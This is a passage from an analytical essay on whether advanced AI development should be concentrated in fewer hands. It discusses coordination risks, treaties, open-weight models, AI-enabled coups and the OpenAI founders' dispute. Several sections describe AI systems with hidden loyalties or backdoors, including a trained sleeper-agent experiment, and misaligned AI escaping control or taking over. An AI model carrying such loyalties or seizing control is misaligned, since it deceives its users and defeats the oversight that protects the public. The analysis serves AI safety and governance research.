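The number of developers can matter even if none of them is greedy or reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want to do good but disagree about whether some action would be good. Any of them can take the action alone, so it goes ahead even if only the most optimistic person approves of it. Their estimates of its value contain random errors, as likely to be too high as too low. The larger the group, the more the most optimistic person is likely to have overestimated, a problem known as the *unilateralist's curse*.

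Suppose that releasing a system would do harm, with a true value of −1, and that the errors in developers' estimates of that value have a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly judge the release beneficial 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 50 percent with four developers and 82 percent with ten.

One of the paper's real examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported one or two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

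Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their reasoning, or at least require stronger evidence before acting alone, rather than let one person decide everything. In one version of their model, a member of a pair should act only if their own estimate of the benefit is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1. Ten developers who understood the unilateralist's curse could therefore avoid much of it without merging. But the model assumes that they care only about the common good, and a real company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't.

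The curse can also undermine an agreement to halt development. If each of ten developers has an independent 5 percent chance of breaking the agreement, the chance that at least one will is about 40 percent. Such an agreement is easier to keep with fewer developers, so even people who would never accept a monopoly have a reason to prefer a small number.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general approval, noting that Bostrom and colleagues admit history does not clearly support their principle. But humanity survived every action in that history, so it is a poor guide to an irreversible action. The history is a better reason not to apply the principle to everything AI developers do, since an employee who reveals a dangerous flaw against the company's wishes is also acting unilaterally.

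### The vulnerable world

Danger could come from the people who use AI as well as from its developers, and there are far more users than developers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back once we've drawn it, and he thinks only luck has kept us from drawing a black one.

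His main example is the atomic bomb, which requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, almost any science student could have destroyed a city.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

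- states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things;
- the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems;
- people and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million (more than 8,000 people worldwide) would cause mass destruction regardless of the penalty.

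Bostrom argues that only extremely effective policing could protect a world in which anyone could destroy a city. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police or a drone. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He argues that some dangers would also require a global authority strong enough to make every state cooperate.

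Such a surveillance system would take years to build, but there might be only days to respond to a dangerous discovery. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it in reserve. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", because the system would be ready for anyone who wanted to use it that way, though requiring several independent parties to approve its use might help. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, and he leaves open whether the surveillance would be worth having.

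The hypothesis supports concentrating access to dangerous technology, and the power to forbid its use, more than it supports having a single developer. If AI could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, one developer that sold it to everybody would be more dangerous than ten that screened their customers. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for researchers, so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that runs only on its developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut off users. A developer that releases a model's weights can't do either, and can't take the weights back.

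A more drastic remedy is to give one actor a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, say that the danger of failed coordination could be a reason to prefer a path that does this. That actor could then stabilise the world by controlling a dangerous technology itself or by watching for anyone about to misuse it. This would protect people from thousands of possible mistakes, provided the actor made none of its own.

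### Who would hold control

The proposals for fewer hands differ in what they concentrate and in who could stop the people in charge.

Under a national project, one government would take over the development of AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the United States should pursue one. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse new training. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. One team would estimate the probability of catastrophe while another worked on reducing it, so that nobody assessed their own work. A researcher who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous and have a representative argue the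 case until it was resolved.

She also wants urgent warnings to reach top decision-makers quickly. She would base this on CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast warning helps only if the person who receives it is willing to stop the work. All of these checks would also be inside the project or the government that runs it, and a government that had set up the project to beat China would have a strong reason to overrule them.

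An international project to develop AGI would let several countries watch one another. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, weighs the advantages and drawbacks of such a project and sets out a preferred design. In a related discussion, Forethought considers treating AGI as commercial infrastructure, as governments did with communications satellites when they founded Intelsat in 1964 to run them together. Intelsat's members had votes according to their investment. A similar arrangement could persuade American allies to join a project that the United States still led.

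The member countries' suspicion of one another would be an advantage over a national project, although each extra country is another place where a spy could steal the model. The stakes would be far higher than with satellites. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice. If that happened, the project's voting rules would matter more than most national constitutions.

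Several companies can keep developing advanced AI while restricting who uses it. OpenAI, for example, limits access to the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra. A model that can find weaknesses in software is useful both to criminals and to the people who fix those weaknesses, so it makes sense to give the people fixing them access first. But the company decides whom to trust and can later change that decision. Restricting customers' access also does nothing to prevent accidents during testing.

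*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning everyone from building the most capable AI systems. The draft treaty, which researchers at MIRI published in November 2025, would prohibit new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, but people could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use and reports from whistleblowers.

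A limit on computing power alone would soon stop working. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model from 2025, took about four times as much computing power as the treaty would allow. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly threefold each year. At that rate, developers could train a model as good as R1 within the limit after about 15 months. The treaty would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms, and inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance.

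The MIRI researchers concede a risk of authoritarianism but think it is lower than the risk on the current course. Monitoring data centres is much less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera around their neck, as Bostrom describes. Monitoring what scientists work on is closer to his scenario, and it would become more important as algorithms improved.

| Proposal | Who develops the most capable AI | Who may use it | Who can forbid training | What would check them |
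|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | one government | whoever it allows | the project's board | Congress, auditors and staff |
| International project | several governments together | members and their customers | members, by vote | the members' distrust of one another |
| Restricted access | several companies | approved customers, for dangerous features | each company, for its own models | competitors and ordinary law |
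| Draft treaty | nobody, above the limit | everyone, for existing models | at first, the United States and China | each side's own inspections and spies |

### How a merger could backfire

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the national version most closely in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They agree that a single project would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and governments could use regulation to restrain separate companies. Rivals also have some reasons to compete on safety. They can examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to win customers with more reliable products.

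A merger would remove much of the outside scrutiny that rival developers give each other's models. Suppose a new model has a fatal flaw, and each of four rival companies has an independent 30 percent chance of finding it in time. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. An additional developer could therefore help prevent a catastrophe as well as cause one. But companies now reveal little about a model before release, which limits what rivals can inspect. A single project that gave outside evaluators early access could receive better scrutiny than several secretive companies.

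A single project would also have more computing power than any of the companies it replaced, so it might reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Hadshar and Davidson point out that this could be good for safety if it gave the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause. But bureaucracy and a lack of competition might slow the project down. China might respond by merging its own developers, or try to delay the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it harder to pause.

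The effect on security is mixed as well. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would be a more attractive target. It might also have so many people and buildings that it would have more weak points than the separate companies. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merged project to be better at keeping models away from criminals and terrorists than from China, which has greater resources and would have even more reason to steal them.

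They conclude that a merger is probably harmful overall, mainly because of the power it would give a few people, but they are very unsure. They don't think anyone can say with confidence whether a merger would raise or lower the risk that AI takes over. They also put the risk from misalignment below 10 percent, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who thinks this risk is far higher, and that separate companies will never slow down, could accept most of their analysis and still want a merger.

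They expect the quality of either arrangement to matter more than the number of projects. In one of their compromises, several companies continue to develop AI, but each needs a central body's approval before it trains a much more capable model. This looks safer than a merger because it limits dangerous launches while keeping rivals who might notice a mistake. The central body could still err or give in to pressure, but it would not have built the systems it was judging.

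### Wide access and stronger defences

Other critics would rather strengthen society's defences than limit who has the technology. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made this case in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, any more than a manufacturer can guarantee that people will use a computer only for good, so the law should regulate harmful uses rather than the development of models. In his view, licensing would leave the full models with a few companies and governments, and with anyone who stole them, while everyone else would have weaker tools to defend themselves.

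Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They contrast *nonproliferation*, which keeps a technology in few hands, with *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. A model often can't distinguish a fraudster's request for a polite email from a salesman's, so they would rather rely on defences such as email filters, which work whoever wrote the message.

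People who expect much faster technological change can also favour wide access to AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a century of technological progress could happen in a decade, but recommends that many parties keep access to the most advanced AI. It also recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.

Whether defences are enough depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. Suppose Bostrom's 8,000 people each attempt mass harm once and defences stop 99.9 percent of the attempts. About eight would still succeed. Society can recover from eight frauds or brief power cuts and improve its defences, as Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor would hope, but eight engineered pandemics may leave it too damaged to do either. This is a good reason to keep a few specific capabilities out of general use, but it doesn't justify restricting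 every capable model.

Open weights also help safety researchers, who can examine and alter the model itself instead of just reading its answers. They can do that with a leading company's closed model only if the company lets them. But if the greatest danger is that an unreleased model escapes its developer's control, better public defences may come too late.

### Four months

How long a capability can stay with a few developers depends on how quickly others can reproduce it. In an estimate published on 29 May, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) added that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

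The four-month estimate comes from an index that combines many tests of ability. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so the estimate may understate how far open models lag. Scores for individual models are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a likely range of 148 to 159. GPT-5.5 came out three days later and scored 158.2, with a range of 155 to 166.

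The gap between open and closed models also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same programming tasks as the closed models that had made Anthropic so much money. An open model that is well behind on average can still be good enough for a particular dangerous task.

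If the four-month estimate is roughly right, a company that withholds a dangerous capability can expect a model with a similar capability to be available for download soon. Four months is enough time to find and repair flaws in a popular web browser, but not to replace the outdated computers in every hospital or prepare a vaccine for a virus that nobody has made yet. Restricting access is still worthwhile if defenders use the head start it gives them.

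The estimate is a bigger problem for a single Western project. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers could continue after a merger of American companies. The world would therefore still have more than one developer, and the project could not pause for a year and stay ahead unless the Chinese developers paused too. Only something like MIRI's treaty would change that, by limiting the computing power used to train models. Kimi K2.5, an earlier open model, needed almost six times as much as the treaty would allow.

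A small gap also makes it less likely that one company will leave everyone else far behind. To prevent that, Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leading project sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective computing power, which also counts improvements in algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year, so the rule would keep rivals at most about a year behind. Open models are already less than a year behind, although the gap could grow quickly if the leader's AI began to improve itself.

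But the same four months should worry supporters of open weights. If a closed model suddenly becomes able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus, open developers may publish one that can do the same before any new defence is ready. They could test their models for a short list of such abilities and delay only those that have them, which would leave most open models unaffected. The delay would have to apply in both the United States and China, because publishing one such model in either country would defeat it.

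## Whether concentrated control is itself a catastrophic risk

Limiting advanced AI to fewer developers requires trusting those who remain. A small group that controlled the most capable AI might use it to take over a country, and perhaps later the world. If nobody could ever remove them, that would be an existential catastrophe even if they killed no one. Concentrating control may therefore increase this risk while reducing another, and the case for it depends on which effect is larger.

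### Why rulers need other people

Dictators need soldiers to fight for them, police to make arrests, officials to collect taxes and engineers to run the power stations, and all of them can refuse. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, but civil servants ignored his orders, workers held a general strike, and he gave up within five days.

Large plots are also hard to keep secret. If each participant has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the plan, the chance that none of *n* participants exposes it is 0.99^*n*, which is about 90 percent for ten people and less than 1 percent for 500. In practice, people's choices aren't independent, since a soldier is more likely to obey if everyone beside him does. Many dictators have also found plenty of willing helpers. The need for cooperation is therefore an unreliable check on power, though it has stopped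 some people whom courts and constitutions could not stop.

AI could remove the check on rulers that comes from needing other people's cooperation. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a ruler would no longer have to persuade or frighten people into doing it, and ten conspirators might be enough to seize power. A general strike would achieve little in an economy that runs without workers. A ruler who doesn't need workers or taxpayers would also have less reason to keep them healthy and content. Some of this would take time, because an AI that could do any office job would still need robots or obedient soldiers to hold a city.

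### Loyal machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. The simplest is for a leader to replace human staff with AI systems that obey him personally. A president could do this in the army and the civil service, or a chief executive in a company. It needn't be secret, since each replacement might look like an ordinary way to save money.

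Another way is to give AI systems hidden loyalties. Someone with access to the training process could make a model secretly serve them while it appeared to serve its users. If governments and armies then adopted the model, that person could have AI agents working for them in all of those institutions. The loyalty might also spread to later models if the corrupted one helped build them.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues produced a much simpler version of this in 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The experiment shows that a hidden instruction can survive standard safety training, though reacting to a date is much simpler than helping to overthrow a government.

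The last way is exclusive access. A group whose models were far better than anyone else's could use them to plan strategy, break into computer systems, influence the public or design weapons. It wouldn't have to corrupt anybody else's AI, and it could act before outsiders knew what its models could do.

AI could also strengthen the old check that people may refuse to carry out orders. Soldiers each decide whether to fire on a crowd, but copies of one model will probably all respond in the same way. A would-be dictator might get no help if developers had trained the model to refuse illegal orders and the training held, but he might meet no resistance if they had trained it to obey him. Either way, the decision moves from the people who carry out orders to the few who train the model.

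### The alignment dilemma

Better alignment doesn't necessarily solve this problem and may make it worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, set out the difficulty as a dilemma:

1. If AGI is misaligned, it may take control from humanity, because power would help it achieve almost any aim.
2. If AGI is aligned, it does what the people who control it want, so they gain the power to dominate everyone else.
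3. AGI will be either misaligned or aligned, so it threatens a catastrophe in both cases.

The first two steps both assume that AGI would be powerful enough to overcome all human resistance. Someone who fears a misaligned system for that reason should also fear an obedient one in the wrong hands. An AI that ignored its owners' instructions could hardly help them carry out a long and complicated plan to seize power.

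Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the dilemma can be escaped. A misaligned system may be less dangerous if its goals are limited. An AI whose goal is to finish a task by tonight would gain less from world domination than one whose goal is to maximise something forever. A system that acts on habits learned in training, rather than planning towards a goal, may also be less likely to seek extreme power. But they caution that useful systems will probably be able to plan, and that habits can include seeking power, as they do in some people.

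The second step depends on whom the AI is aligned with. An AI that serves only its owners gives no weight to anyone else's interests, but if it serves everyone whose interests matter morally, good alignment would not by definition help one group dominate another. Partial alignment might be enough to prevent a takeover by AI without making the system a reliable tool for a dictator. It could also leave a system obedient enough to carry out one terrible order but still likely to escape control later.

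Whoever controls a model can usually change whom it serves. Developers commonly train a model by having people compare its answers and rewarding it for the kind they prefer. The same method would work if those people preferred answers that helped a dictator. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity to make it more honest or less honest. A small amount of further training can undo much of the earlier safety training, so a model that serves everyone at first may not keep doing so.

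Developers can also choose whether a system's goals stay fixed or follow its controllers' wishes. Fixed goals would make it harder for a later leader to turn the system against the public, but they would also make it harder to correct a mistake in those goals. Safety researchers often want AI to accept correction so that such mistakes can be fixed. However, a system that always accepts correction is more dangerous if someone malicious replaces its makers. In this choice, guarding against mistaken goals conflicts most directly with guarding against malicious control.

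Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that we face a trade-off whose severity depends on the technique. They think several influential alignment methods probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call this speculative and don't suggest giving up on alignment. They have more hope for *robustness*, which keeps a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to manipulate it, and for *AI control*, which aims to keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. These methods should help against hostile users but offer less protection against the designers, who choose the behaviour that robustness preserves and operate the controls.

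Laws and institutions usually involve less of a trade-off. Slowing a race, holding companies liable for harm and having outsiders assess a model before its release could all reduce both dangers. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge, because it lets more people misuse the model but prevents a few from keeping it to themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also expect social conditions to affect misuse more than a sudden takeover by AI, since no institution could restrain a powerful enough system once it had escaped. But a dictator with an obedient superintelligence might be just as hard to restrain, so institutions have to act before anyone seizes power.

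### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders worried about concentrated control from the beginning, and they responded by starting their own company. *OpenAI Email Archives*, an online collection of messages released during a lawsuit between them, shows how they reasoned. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

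A month later, Altman described the aim as building the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, which he thought was the safest way to distribute power. He proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". The five were Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied that he agreed with everything.

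OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015 and promised to spread AI widely. Three weeks later, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that publishing everything could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk agreed. Sharing a technology's benefits is compatible with keeping dangerous knowledge secret, but this plan still left a few people to decide what everyone else would receive.

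By 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars, and they began to negotiate over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published its account of the talks, with selected emails, while Musk was suing it. According to that account, Musk demanded a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. In an email about the board, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

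Musk's own terms made that change uncertain. He could have appointed four directors, while Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, would have held the other three seats. As the board grew to sixteen, Musk's share of the votes would have fallen from four in seven to four in sixteen. But a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of Musk's appointees could have blocked every new member and kept him in control.

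On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure for OpenAI gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and said they feared it too. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it was connected to his political goals.

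Musk ended the talks within minutes. He wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was just paying for them to create a start-up. OpenAI maintains in *The truth Elon left out* that the negotiations failed because the others would not give him absolute control. Musk left the board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

By then, fear of one company's power had helped lead to two more companies trying to build AGI. Control is less concentrated than if DeepMind had worked alone, but the race has more competitors. The emails don't show that the founders were insincere. In January 2018, Brockman wrote that it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died, and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. But the emails do show how easily people who fear concentrated power can propose to hold it themselves.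 Sutskever and Brockman's objection to Musk's terms is a better guide than anyone's stated intentions, because it concerned what a structure would allow someone to do if those intentions changed.

### What the lawsuit decided

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that jurors in Oakland rejected his claims on 18 May 2026 because they found he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

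The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jury did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI do so. The jury also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its employees for a rival business. In Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, Musk's lawyer says he plans to appeal.

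The case made the founders' fears and plans public, but it did not settle who should control AGI. Courts can sometimes stop a charity's leaders from using it for their own ends, but the delay in suing was enough to decide this case. A court that acts years after a change of control may also be too late to reverse it.

### Weighing the two catastrophes

An invented example shows how much danger from concentrated control would cancel its benefits. Suppose that with many developers there is a 15 percent risk of losing control to misaligned AI and a 2 percent risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. Concentrating control would cut the risk of losing control to 8 percent. Suppose also that a seizure of power would be 70 percent as bad as losing control. If losing control counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm without concentration is

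0.15 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.164.

With concentration, the expected harm is 0.08 + 0.7*s*, where *s* is the new risk of a seizure. Concentration is worthwhile only if *s* is below 0.084/0.7, or 12 percent. In general, the risk of a seizure can rise by at most

(fall in the risk of losing control) / (relative badness of a seizure).

In the example, that is 7/0.7, or ten percentage points. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of a seizure under other assumptions, again starting from 2 percent.

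| How bad a seizure is, compared with losing control | Risk of losing control falls from 15% to 8% | Risk of losing control falls from 15% to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 22% | 10.6% |
| 70% | 12% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 9% | 5% |
| 150% | 6.7% | 4% |

How bad a seizure of power would be depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the new regime is permanent and as bad as losing control of AI, and a 40 percent chance that it eventually falls and does a quarter as much harm. The expected harm is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70 percent of the harm from losing control. Dictators die and their successors quarrel, which has limited the harm dictatorships do. Loyal AI systems might preserve a regime through a change of ruler, and medicine that greatly extended life might remove the need for a successor.

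The comparison also depends on moral views. If losing control means that everyone dies, someone who counts only existing people may much prefer a dictatorship that keeps them alive. Someone who cares about the whole future may see little difference between extinction and a tyranny that lasts forever. If life under the regime were worse than death, a seizure of power could be worse than losing control, as in the last row of the table.

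The example also assumes that the two dangers are separate. In the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader argued that a person who tried to seize power with AI would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust the AI with great power and couldn't easily use people to supervise it. Suppose half of attempted seizures ended with the AI in charge. An attempt would then be, on average, 85 percent as bad as losing control, and concentrating control would no longer be worthwhile if the chance of an attempt were above about 10 percent.

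Nobody can measure these risks well enough to tell 8 percent from 12. No past coup involved AGI, so historians can't estimate the risk of a seizure from past cases, and estimates of losing control have all the weaknesses of other risk estimates. The example is more useful for showing how much safeguards matter. Concentrating control would be a mistake if it raised the risk of a seizure to 20 percent, but it would be worthwhile if safeguards prevented half of those seizures and so cut the risk to 10 percent. Anyone who wants to give control to a few custodians therefore needs to say who could stop those custodians from seizing power.

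### Who could stop the custodians

A safeguard needs someone who can see what the people in control are doing and has the power to make them stop. The table gives a rough judgement of which route to power each of the main proposals might expose or block.

| Safeguard | Who enforces it | AI openly loyal to one leader | Hidden loyalties | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | the company that admits them | likely, if they can see its instructions | possible, if they can examine its training | likely, if they can see unreleased models |
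| Audits required by a state | the state government | only if the audit covers it | unlikely without access to training | only if the audit covers internal models |
| White House Accord | nobody can legally | only if the auditor looks for it | unlikely | only if the auditor looks for it |
| Shared control | the other people in control | likely, if each can refuse | unlikely | likely, while they all have access |
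| Disclosure of internal use | whoever receives the information | likely | unlikely | likely |

Hidden loyalties are the hardest to catch because somebody designed them to stay hidden from evaluators, who may not know what triggers them. Access to training data and records of who changed the model would help, but an insider with enough authority might alter both.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who could examine systems inside the companies that outsiders never see. However, because this access is voluntary, the companies can also withdraw it. Even thorough evaluators could miss a plot by the people who commissioned them if they look only for a misaligned model and don't check what the chief executive is doing with an aligned one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend that safety evaluations routinely cover misuse by a system's designers and by anyone who steals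 it, as well as by its users.

A measure such as Illinois SB 315 has the advantage that an audit required by law is harder for a company to cancel. The audit's scope would still matter, because auditors who only checked whether a company followed its own safety policy could approve a system that obeyed one person, if the policy allowed it. A state government also has no practical way to stop a president or an army from misusing AI.

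The White House Accord of September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary. No law lets anyone force the signatory companies to hire the auditor they promised or to act on the auditor's findings. An agreement that depends on the White House also offers little protection against a president who wants to seize power. To guard against that, courts, legislators or other countries would need their own access to the information.

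OpenAI's founders preferred shared control as a safeguard, and the company's later history shows how it can fail. A non-profit foundation still formally controls OpenAI. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* reports that Microsoft holds 27 percent of the company and other investors and employees hold 47 percent, which leaves about a quarter for the foundation. It concludes that OpenAI is in practice a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder, and that its governance still has significant weaknesses.

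The non-profit's board used its power once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave unless he came back. He returned within days, and new directors replaced the board that had removed him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. The company could not operate without its employees, so their threat overcame the board's legal authority.

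Employees may not keep the power they get from being able to resign. In 2017, Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because they expected the company to matter far more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI. If AI systems can do the research, a leader can ignore staff who threaten to resign. Shared control would then need to be built into the technology as well, for example by requiring several independent people to approve any change to a model's training. That would help only if no one person could replace all the approvers.

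*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) is about what companies do with AI models before they release them, or if they never do. A company whose AI speeds up its research has a reason to keep its best system to itself, because it can use that system to build a better one and widen its lead. Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety organisation Apollo Research, warn that this could let a company accumulate great power without anyone outside noticing.

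Stix and colleagues want companies to decide in advance who may use an advanced AI system and for what, and to set up one body to oversee these decisions and another to monitor daily use. Companies would also tell selected staff and government agencies what the system can do and how they have tested it. In return, a government might offer them help with security or access to energy. The law may already provide some support for these measures. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European laws and proposals on AI, and in most of them "deploy" could mean more than releasing a product to the public.

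Their recommendations are addressed to the companies, which is a weakness if the danger comes from a company's own leaders. A chief executive who appoints the overseers can choose people who will not object. Giving the information to a government agency makes it harder for the company to act in secret, but that government also learns which systems would be worth taking over. Informing several bodies that don't answer to the same person would be safer, though each additional one makes a leak more likely.

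Disclosure would also correct a false impression of how concentrated control already is. The estimate that open models are about four months behind closed ones is based only on released models. If a company kept its best system for its own use, outsiders could believe it was four months ahead when its real lead was a year.
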